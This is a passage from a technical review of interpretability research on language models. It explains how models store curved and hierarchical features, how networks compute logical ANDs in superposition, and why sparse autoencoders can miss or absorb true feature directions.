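A curve is also a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinct. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions, while putting them all along a single direction would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. A curve through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts, although some distant counts then overlap slightly.

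Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by removing the counting subspace, which increased the model's prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count inside the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the weekday circle because the researchers also traced the steps that construct and read the curve. However, they chose a variable whose value they could calculate for every token, which isn't possible for most concepts. They also note that the counting subspace is unlikely to share its dimensions with many other features because it is active so often.

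### Categories and hierarchies

Other concepts are nested. For example, a robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive an arrangement for such concepts from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by the inner product between the final activation vector and the token's output vector. They measure angles after rescaling the space so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, should have perpendicular directions.

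Moving from "animal" to "bird" should change which animals the model is likely to name, without changing whether it names an animal. The difference between the two concept vectors should therefore be perpendicular to the vector for "animal":

⟨w_animal, w_bird − w_animal⟩ = 0, which means ⟨w_animal, w_bird⟩ = ‖w_animal‖².

Reading "animal" from an activation that contains only the bird vector thus gives the full value for "animal". This value is correct because every bird is an animal, although under an ordinary account of superposition the overlap between the two vectors would be interference. For several categories at the same level, such as mammal, bird and fish, the theory predicts that their vectors lie at the corners of a simplex.

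Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and Llama 3 models. The vectors generally separated words in a category from other words. Subtracting a broader concept's vector from a narrower one's, such as animal from bird, gave a vector close to perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. If the two original vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be about −0.7 instead of 0. But part of this result may come from the estimation method, which also uses the words for birds to estimate the animal vector.

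The simplex prediction is easier to satisfy, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for much larger simplices. Finding a simplex is therefore weak evidence unless its angles or its effect on the output also match a prediction. The results concern the vectors used for output, so they don't establish how earlier layers arrange the same concepts.

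### Recovering a curve from labelled examples

A linear probe normally tests one chosen quantity, such as the year a film came out. Modell's Manifold Probe instead searches for all the functions of the year that a linear readout can predict. It first finds the function f and the readout v that minimise the average of

(f(z) − ⟨v, h⟩ − b)²,

where z is the year and b is an offset. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out a constant, and a penalty keeps it smooth. The method then finds further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Finally, it regresses the activation vectors on each function fₖ to find the direction uₖ along which the network writes it. The estimated curve is

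φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … .

The method thus estimates the readout and storage directions separately. With unlimited data, it recovers the curve exactly if the rest of the input's meaning is independent of z.

Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and about 17,400 places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict from the activations than the year or the coordinates. After a rotation chosen to make them easier to interpret, the time functions roughly separated the decades, and many of the place functions distinguished individual states. Adding vectors that follow the time curve could shift the release year in the model's completions.

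The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. If the proportion of songs to books changes with the decade in the sample, the time curve the probe finds can include some of the difference between songs and books. The method also requires someone to name the concept and label its values, so it cannot discover unexpected concepts.

### How dictionaries cover a curve

SAEs do not need labels, but each latent can only add a nonnegative multiple of a single direction. An SAE therefore needs at least three latents to represent a whole circle exactly, because two can only produce points in the wedge between their directions.

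Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. An SAE can also tile the manifold with local detectors. The researchers call the result shattering if different regions use almost separate sets of latents, and dilution if the sets overlap but no compact group covers the whole manifold. Reconstruction can be accurate in all of these cases, so a low error is not enough to tell them apart.

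They tested this on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B with five kinds of SAE. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A researcher who examined one of these latents would see only part of how the model represents years.

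Tiling also makes it harder to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on latents for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between directions failed to separate the three groups. Two measures worked best: how often latents were active together, and an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates which latents directly make each other more or less likely to be active. Local detectors for distant parts of a curve may never be active together, so a tendency to exclude each other can help show that they belong to the same group.

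Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found their circles through cosine similarity, and the reply to Mendel's post reported that a measure of joint activity had not produced interesting groups. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison covered only three latents for each of three concepts, so it doesn't show which measure works best in general. Their method did find a group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text, which they had not labelled in advance.

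*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds groups into the dictionary instead of grouping its entries afterwards. Its block-sparse dictionary is made up of small sets of directions, called blocks. For each input, two of its three versions keep only the k blocks with the largest total activity and allow any combination of positive and negative values within them. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block shows which value the concept takes.

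On artificial data made by summing lines, circles and other shapes, single blocks reconstructed their matching shapes with an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard SAE. Recording which entries are active also takes fewer bits with blocks. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas identifying 30 active separate latents out of 3,000 takes about 239.

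Fel and colleagues added this description length to the lengths needed to store the values, the remaining error and the dictionary. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total description. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used about three. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block covered curves at every orientation, where earlier researchers had described a family of separate curve detectors.

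Block dictionaries can still split a shape across two blocks. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) mixed 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions. Their block dictionary reached an average R² of 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE of the same size, but it split some of the shapes. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, even when it matched the number of shapes. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. Attempts to train blocks of different sizes together failed, so researchers must still choose one size for all blocks, as well as the number of blocks and how many may be active. Both papers' tests on trained networks used models that process images, so they don't show how well the method works for language.

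### One circle or seven directions

The weekday circle has two possible descriptions. It could be one two-dimensional feature whose angle gives the day. Or it could be seven one-dimensional features, one per day, whose directions form a circle because the days are correlated. Suppose the direction for day j is

wⱼ = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)).

When only day j is active, at full strength, the seven-feature description gives the hidden vector h = wⱼ. A single circular feature at the angle 2πj/7 gives the same vector. Plots of hidden vectors from text that mentions one day at a time therefore look the same under both descriptions.

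If the days of the week form a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. We would not necessarily expect this from separate features for each day. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they moved the layer 2 activation along this curve in equal steps, activations in later layers and the model's outputs changed little near each day and rapidly between days. These regions of low sensitivity around each day also extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like seven spokes of a wheel.

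Earlier work had found smooth changes in output, but Gupta and colleagues saw them only when they intervened near the end of the network. Mixing two activations there mixes their output probabilities almost directly, whether or not the model has a concept for the point between them.

The researchers then tested whether points between neighbouring days on the circle represent times of day. Clock times moved the representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of equal size outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

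Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence named two possible days, the activation usually stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered. The researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that most of the scatter came from context, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

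This is good evidence against a continuous weekday variable in the models tested, but weaker evidence for seven separate features. A feature with seven possible values can still need two dimensions, and later layers can still use its angle for arithmetic. The patching results in Mistral are consistent with such use. However, Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama solves calendar problems with base-10 addition and can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

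Researchers could help separate the explanations by training language models on text in which the co-occurrence statistics put the days in one order and the arithmetic problems require another. The statistics would have to include other words linked to particular days, since seasonal words were enough to keep the months in a circle in Karkada and colleagues' word vectors. The circle should follow the first order if correlations alone arrange the directions, and the second if the model forms the circle as a variable for arithmetic. If a model learns both circles, which is possible, disabling each in turn would show which one the arithmetic depends on.

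In existing models, colour is a better test of continuity than weekdays because real hues exist between red and orange. Researchers could move an early activation along the colour curve in small steps and ask the model to compare the result with known hues. The answers should change steadily if the feature is continuous, but plateau around a few hues and change abruptly between them if the model has separate colour features.

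## Computing with overlapping concepts

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. The line-breaking model in the previous section, for example, combined the space left on a line with the length of the next word to determine whether the word fits. A layer that represents a million features may need to combine many of them, but it has far fewer neurons than there are combinations.

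Most of the theory concerns the AND of two features, such as "this text is in French and about football", which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. No linear readout can compute an AND exactly, even with an offset. The outputs of a linear readout for both features active and for neither active add up to the same total as its two outputs for only one active, but for an AND the first total is 1 and the second is 0. A single ReLU neuron can compute it, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. Every other logical function of two features can then be computed linearly from the features and their AND. For example, the OR is f₁ + f₂ minus the AND, and the XOR, which is 1 when exactly one feature is active, is f₁ + f₂ minus twice the AND.

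A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so no layer can have a separate neuron for each pair. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

### Detecting ANDs in a stored vector

The width of the stored vector is not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues calculate how wide it must be if each AND does have its own neuron, which adds the inner-product readings of the two features and compares the total with a common cut-off. The total is about 2 when both features are active and about 1 when only one is. With random directions, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of √(k/m). In these units, the largest downward error among pairs of active features is about 2√(2 ln k). The largest upward error among pairs with one active feature is about √(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d−k)). Both errors have to fit into the gap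 of 1, which gives

m = k ( 3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d−k)) )².

For a million features with 64 active, this is about 12,400 dimensions, roughly three times what the same kind of readout needs to identify the active features themselves. At that width, the answers for all pairs are right on nearly every input. Bringing the average number of errors close to zero takes slightly more, about 13,000 dimensions, because one badly misread feature spoils many ANDs at once, and rare inputs can therefore contribute a large share of the errors.

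A vector of this size is realistic, but 500 billion neurons are not. A practical layer would have to compute many ANDs with the same neurons.

### The universal-AND construction

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer that makes the ANDs of all pairs readable at once. It works as follows:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1. A feature belongs to the subset with probability p.
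2. Each neuron has an offset of −1, so it is silent unless at least two features in its subset are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose that there are 10,000 neurons and p is 0.1. Each feature then belongs to about 1,000 subsets, each pair to about 100 and each triple to about 10. If features A, B and C are active, and D and E are not, the average readings are:

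| Pair | Correct value | Average reading | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.1 | C is in a tenth of the subsets |
| A and D | 0 | 0.2 | B and C are each in a tenth of the subsets |
| D and E | 0 | 0.03 | a few subsets contain two or three of A, B and C |

Other active features can only raise a reading, so the reading for a true AND is never below 1, but they can also cause false positives. When k features are active, the reading for a pair with one active member is about (k − 1)p, so the construction needs sparse inputs and small subsets. With at most three active features, the 10,000 neurons in the example would be enough even for a million features. A standard tail bound shows that randomly chosen subsets almost certainly keep every false reading below 1, for every pair and every such input.

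Hänni and colleagues prove a more demanding result, in which every reading must be within ε of the correct value. Halving the error means halving p, and keeping the same number of neurons per pair then takes four times as many neurons. With n neurons, they set p to (log d)²/√n, which leaves about (log d)⁴ neurons for each pair. For a fixed k, they show that a width of order

(log d)⁸ / ε²

is sufficient. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, only 20 times fewer than the number of pairs. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives more neurons than one per pair. It also omits a constant factor, so it is a statement about growth and not an estimate of what the construction needs. The example with 10,000 neurons shows how large the difference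 can be.

So far, each feature has had its own input to the layer, but the MLP in a transformer has to read overlapping features from the residual stream. Hänni and colleagues therefore replace each input with a linear readout of the feature. Every neuron then also picks up interference from the readouts it adds together, and the sufficient width rises to order √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

A deep network has to repeat such steps, and the errors of one layer carry into the inputs of the next. The boundary between inputs with a feature and inputs without it therefore needs a margin of some minimum size. If the margin can be arbitrarily small, there are pairs of features whose AND no single MLP layer can make separable. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with correction layers that reduce the interference. They state that such a network, with width proportional to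 d^(2/3)k² up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a circuit with d logic gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues, however, describe the proof as a sketch.

Correction would make a network's output insensitive to small changes in its activations. Hänni and colleagues cite plateaus of this kind in GPT-2 as weak evidence for correction. Correction might also explain the regions of low sensitivity around each weekday in Llama, but neither finding identifies a correction mechanism in the weights.

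### Why computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on sharing by counting tasks. If a fixed architecture must be able to perform every task in a family by changing only its parameters, then tasks with different correct outputs need different parameter settings. A family of N such tasks therefore needs at least log₂ N bits of parameters.

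In their main family, each task selects d′ different pairs of features and assigns their ANDs to d′ numbered outputs. The same pairs can go to the outputs in d′! different orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is of order d′ log d′. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If the network consists of a fixed number of n-by-n weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, n² must grow at least as fast as the number of bits. The number of neurons is then at least of order

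√(d′ log d′).

With one matrix and eight bits per weight, a million outputs would need at least about 1,500 neurons.

Storing the d′ outputs takes only order log d′ dimensions when a fixed number of them are active, as the section on capacity showed. The number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute in these families grows no faster than n²/log n.

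The bound also covers permutations, tasks that copy d features to d outputs in any required order. Copying involves no logic, but the parameters must still specify where each feature goes. Much of the bound for the AND family likewise comes from specifying the order of the outputs. If any order is acceptable but no errors are allowed, the bound for selecting up to half of all pairs falls to order d′ log(d(d−1)/(2d′)) bits. If some errors are also allowed, it falls to order d′ bits.

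Adler and Shavit show that the ordered bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that the fraction must be measured over inputs that activate a selected pair. When a task selects only a small share of all pairs, a network that always outputs zero is correct on most inputs with two active features.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, not to one particular function. Computing the ANDs of all pairs is a single fixed task, so Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the formula would give without contradicting the bound. In their construction, the weights of a later layer must still specify which ANDs it uses.

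Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. A trained language model is one particular function, so applying this conclusion to it requires the further assumption that its features combine about as arbitrarily as those in a typical task in the family. If the combinations follow regular patterns, a shorter description may be enough.

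Adler and Shavit also construct networks that use order √d′ log d′ neurons, close to their bound. When each input contributes to few outputs, they assign a random set of neurons to each output and route both of its inputs there. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set to each input and rely on the overlaps between these sets. Adler and Shavit's networks are exact and can be chained without accumulating errors, but the basic version allows only two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by order k2ᵏ log d, and for k = 64, 2ᵏ alone is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

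### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had studied a small trained network that computes absolute values as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The most closely studied case since then is a network with 50 neurons that must compute 100 functions. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the resulting dispute, so researchers are largely revising their own result.

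In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a network to test a method for splitting a model's weights into parts. The network has 100 inputs. On each example, most of them are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). It writes each input along a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and 50 neurons read from the stream and add their results to it. The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons apparently only have to supply the ReLUs.

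A network without superposition could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, but Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended too little on sparsity.

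Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found an unintended second task. The 100 random directions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03. When the network reads xᵢ from the stream, it also picks up a little of every other active input. The neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling this interference, so their real target is

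ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is the identity matrix minus the Gram matrix of the input directions. The added term is linear, and a network can reduce its error on that term without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs. Replacing M with random matrices restored the advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03. The researchers also tested whether the mixing term helps training find a shared code that then works without it. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

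The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions most strongly associated with the mixing term. These results are strong evidence that the original advantage came from mixing, though the mechanism is not fully known. Weights derived from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars.

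### A shared code under a different loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each input was active 2 percent of the time. With squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 functions about equally well.

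A higher exponent penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose one solution has errors of 1 and 0 on two functions, and another has an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors total 1 for the first solution and 0.98 for the second, which is nearly equal. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.48, which clearly favours the solution with equal errors. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced similarly even errors.

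Each feature in the network has large positive weights, about 0.34, to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and small negative weights to the others. Each neuron receives large positive weights from 10 to 12 features. When an input is positive, the neurons with large weights for it pass the value on and the output weights combine their outputs, but the ReLUs block negative inputs. Two features share fewer than one neuron on average, so interference stays small when few inputs are active.

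To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the feature, the researchers took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features that use the same number of neurons, and each time the largest output belonged to the second feature. The network's output weights therefore distinguish features by which neurons are active, not by the exact pattern of values.

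They also rebuilt the network from its list of neuron sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Ignoring half the features gave a loss 28 times as high. The researchers also tried random sets, adjusted to reduce overlaps and use all neurons equally. With the same three-number description, these did slightly better than the learned sets, at 1.12 times the trained network's loss.

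This is much better evidence for computation in superposition than the original loss advantage, because the target has no mixing term and the interventions test the proposed mechanism. The solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but the network computes one function of each input rather than ANDs. Its outputs are about 81 percent of the correct value, and this shrinkage limits false signals on inactive features. The remaining variation in the weights improves the loss slightly, for reasons the researchers only partly understand.

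The effect of the loss also appears in larger networks. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with widths from 50 to 400 and measured how many features can be active at once while a linear readout with a cut-off is still guaranteed to detect them all. With squared error, detection was guaranteed for at most one active feature at any width. With fourth-power error, the limit rose from four active features at width 50 to ten at width 400, compared with three and eight for untrained random codes. The relative benefit of training, on the underlying measure, shrank from 42 to 18 percent as width increased. The widest networks may have needed more training, since all the networks were trained for the same number of steps.

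### Other circuits that training finds

Language models are not trained on squared errors or fourth powers, so it is hard to predict what they learn if that depends on the loss. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a loss closer to theirs, which measures the difference between two probability distributions over a vocabulary. A small network received several tokens and had to give each of them equal probability and all other tokens zero. It gave each token a sparse set of neurons, much like the sets in the ReLU network. The hidden layer marked every neuron that belonged to at least one input token, and a token received a high score if all its neurons were marked.

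The network occasionally assigned probability to an extra token whose neurons all also belonged to correct tokens. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, makes the same kind of mistake. Gibson did not find a complete explanation of the weights and does not claim that language models use this method.

Networks trained on ANDs can learn different solutions. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained on logical formulas had channels of shared neurons, similar to the routing that Adler and Shavit had proposed. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on all pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with three active at a time, and found a dense circuit instead. Each neuron had a substantial weight for every feature, typically about 0.1 for three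 quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest.

Each feature has one of two weights in each neuron of this circuit, so any two features divide the neurons into four groups. A weighted sum of the groups' activity gives the AND of the two features, because the ReLU makes the groups respond differently when both are active. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order k²/n for the dense circuit. For the sparse construction it is of order k/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dense circuit is therefore better when few features are active, because it uses more neurons for each AND and averaging over them outweighs the extra noise in each neuron. The network spread every AND across all its neurons, even when it had enough to give each pair of features its own neuron.

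### Readable is not the same as used

Newgas also fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights showed a similar pattern, and the learned two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The ANDs were therefore largely readable from an untrained first layer.

Hänni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They take a layer with random Gaussian weights and no offsets. To read the AND of two features, they compare neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign with neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are active, the average outputs are:

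| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. If the number of active features is fixed, a width of order 1/ε² (up to logarithmic factors) is enough to read every AND to within ε.

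When a linear classifier detects an AND in a language model, the AND may therefore be a by-product of mixing features through a nonlinear layer. Hänni and colleagues suggest this explains a 2024 finding by Sam Marks that classifiers can read XORs of arbitrary, unrelated features from language models. Most of these XORs would be of little use to the model. Newgas adds that reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading one of its inputs, so a classifier with a penalty on large weights will usually learn the simple feature when both fit the training data.

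Fitting the same classifier to a randomly initialised copy of a model shows how much the classifier can read before the model is trained. A higher score in the trained model would not show that later layers use the feature. Showing this requires changing the feature's value inside the network and measuring the effect on the output, as the transplant test did for the 50-neuron network.

Such a test is harder for an AND, because different ANDs share neurons. In the example with 10,000 neurons, adding 1 to the output of each of the 100 neurons for A and B would switch on their AND, but it would also raise the reading of every other pair that contains A or B by about 0.1. This side effect would be negligible if a later layer used only one of those other pairs, but a layer that adds up the readings of many of them could respond to the side effect instead of the AND.

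## What sparse autoencoders recover, and why their size and sparsity are tuned

Most of the theorems so far take the feature directions as known, but a sparse autoencoder has to estimate the directions and the feature values together, from activation vectors alone. The result depends on the training loss, which features occur together, how many latents the dictionary has, and how many latents may be active at once. Researchers set the last two in advance or control them through a penalty.

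### The objective and its assumptions

Let zⱼ ≥ 0 be the activation of latent j and uⱼ its direction, so that an SAE rebuilds the activation vector h as ĥ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … plus a fixed offset. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum, over all latents j, of zⱼ‖uⱼ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Without the factor ‖uⱼ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions in proportion, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

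The penalty also makes every active value too low. If a single feature has value f and its latent has the correct direction with length 1, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the penalty by using a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. In a toy comparison in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, refitting the active values raised them by 22.5 percent for an L1 SAE and changed them by less than 0.1 percent for a TopK SAE. Two later variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

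All these versions can recover a network's features only if several assumptions hold:

- The linear representation hypothesis holds for the layer.
- Each feature has one direction. A curved feature takes several latents, as the weekday and year curves did.
- Few features are active at once. Many weak features in the background would end up in the error or get mixed into other latents.
- One layer contains the whole feature. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because a network might spread a feature over several layers.
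- The data determine the directions. Otherwise two dictionaries can reconstruct every activation vector equally well, and the error cannot show which of them matches the network.

### When the data determine the dictionary

The last assumption, identifiability, has the most theory behind it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which only one efficient sparse dictionary fits the data, and they call its features atomic. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k of d directions, with nonnegative weights, and that different sparse lists of weights always give clearly different vectors. They also assume that every set of k features occurs together somewhere, with weights varied enough to fill the space those k directions span.

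Under these conditions, any other exact dictionary with d directions and at most k active features per input must contain the same directions in a different order. Every exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least k active features on at least one input, and one with fewer than d directions needs at least 2k on at least one input.

Peng and colleagues explain the result by analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a single word for the scene, so they can describe it with one word instead of two. But to describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another for "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

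The condition on combinations is hard to meet. With a million features and 64 active, there are about 2⁹⁸⁰ combinations, so no training set can contain them all. Some combinations of real concepts are also impossible. For example, a text about dogs is always about animals too, and the uniqueness argument fails for such pairs.

### Absorption

Let a be the direction of the parent feature "starts with S" and b the direction of the child feature "is the word *short*". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and each feature has value 1 when active. The child never occurs without the parent. Now take a dictionary whose two directions are a and b + δa, with δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 it is the correct dictionary. For every other δ it still reconstructs both kinds of input perfectly, because

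a + b = (1 − δ)a + (b + δa).

| Active features | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent only | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| parent and child | p₁₁ | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |

The average sum of activations is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀. As δ rises, this sum falls while the error stays at zero, so the penalty pushes δ towards 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent does not activate on "short", and the child latent supplies "starts with S" instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect absorption and proved that it lowers the loss in a hierarchy of this kind.

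Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. The penalty on an input with both features is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of active latents also encourages absorption, because at δ = 1 the word "short" activates one latent instead of two. The encoder can produce these activations by using a − δb as the parent latent's encoder direction, which then differs from its decoder direction.

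If the child also occurred alone, representing b would require (b + δa) − δa, and an SAE can't use the negative activation. This fits Chanin and colleagues' results with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latents for those two features showed absorption and the other two latents stayed correct.

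The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE with about 16,000 latents has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for the word itself activates instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses for the letter S, but it activates so strongly that it contributes about as much of that direction as the S latent normally would. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

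Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent replaces them. The cases a latent misses are a serious problem for anyone using it as a detector, because the examples on which it is active don't reveal them.

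### Accurate reconstructions from wrong directions

An SAE can miss the true directions even when the features have no hierarchy, which absorption requires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and an average of 20 were active in each vector. The researchers trained four types of SAE, each with the correct numbers of total and active latents.

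When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67 percent of the variance. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes.) But BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while a TopK SAE trained on the same data recovered 99.9 percent of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

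They then varied the features' frequencies by more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

This test is hard because, by the formula of Li and colleagues, a readout with one cut-off can identify only about three equally strong features in a space of 100 dimensions, fewer than the 20 in this test. Even an SAE with the true directions would therefore make many errors, so an SAE with wrong directions could score as well. But TopK's success in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to find the true directions.

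Error and recovery can even move in opposite directions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a toy network stored 22 features in eight dimensions, with about one active at a time. TopK SAEs with 128 latents gave these results:

| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

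An SAE with 13 latents available for an eight-dimensional vector can reconstruct it accurately with almost any set of directions. The SAE with the lowest error in the table has the worst dictionary, so error alone would have been a poor way to choose among them.

A latent can also match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Of the 22 features recovered by a well-trained SAE, two had a matching latent that was never active when the feature was present. This happened because toy models tend to form pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The usual recovery score ignores sign, so a latent for one feature in a pair counts as a perfect match for the other, even though the ReLU sets that latent to zero whenever the other feature is present.

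### Random dictionaries as controls

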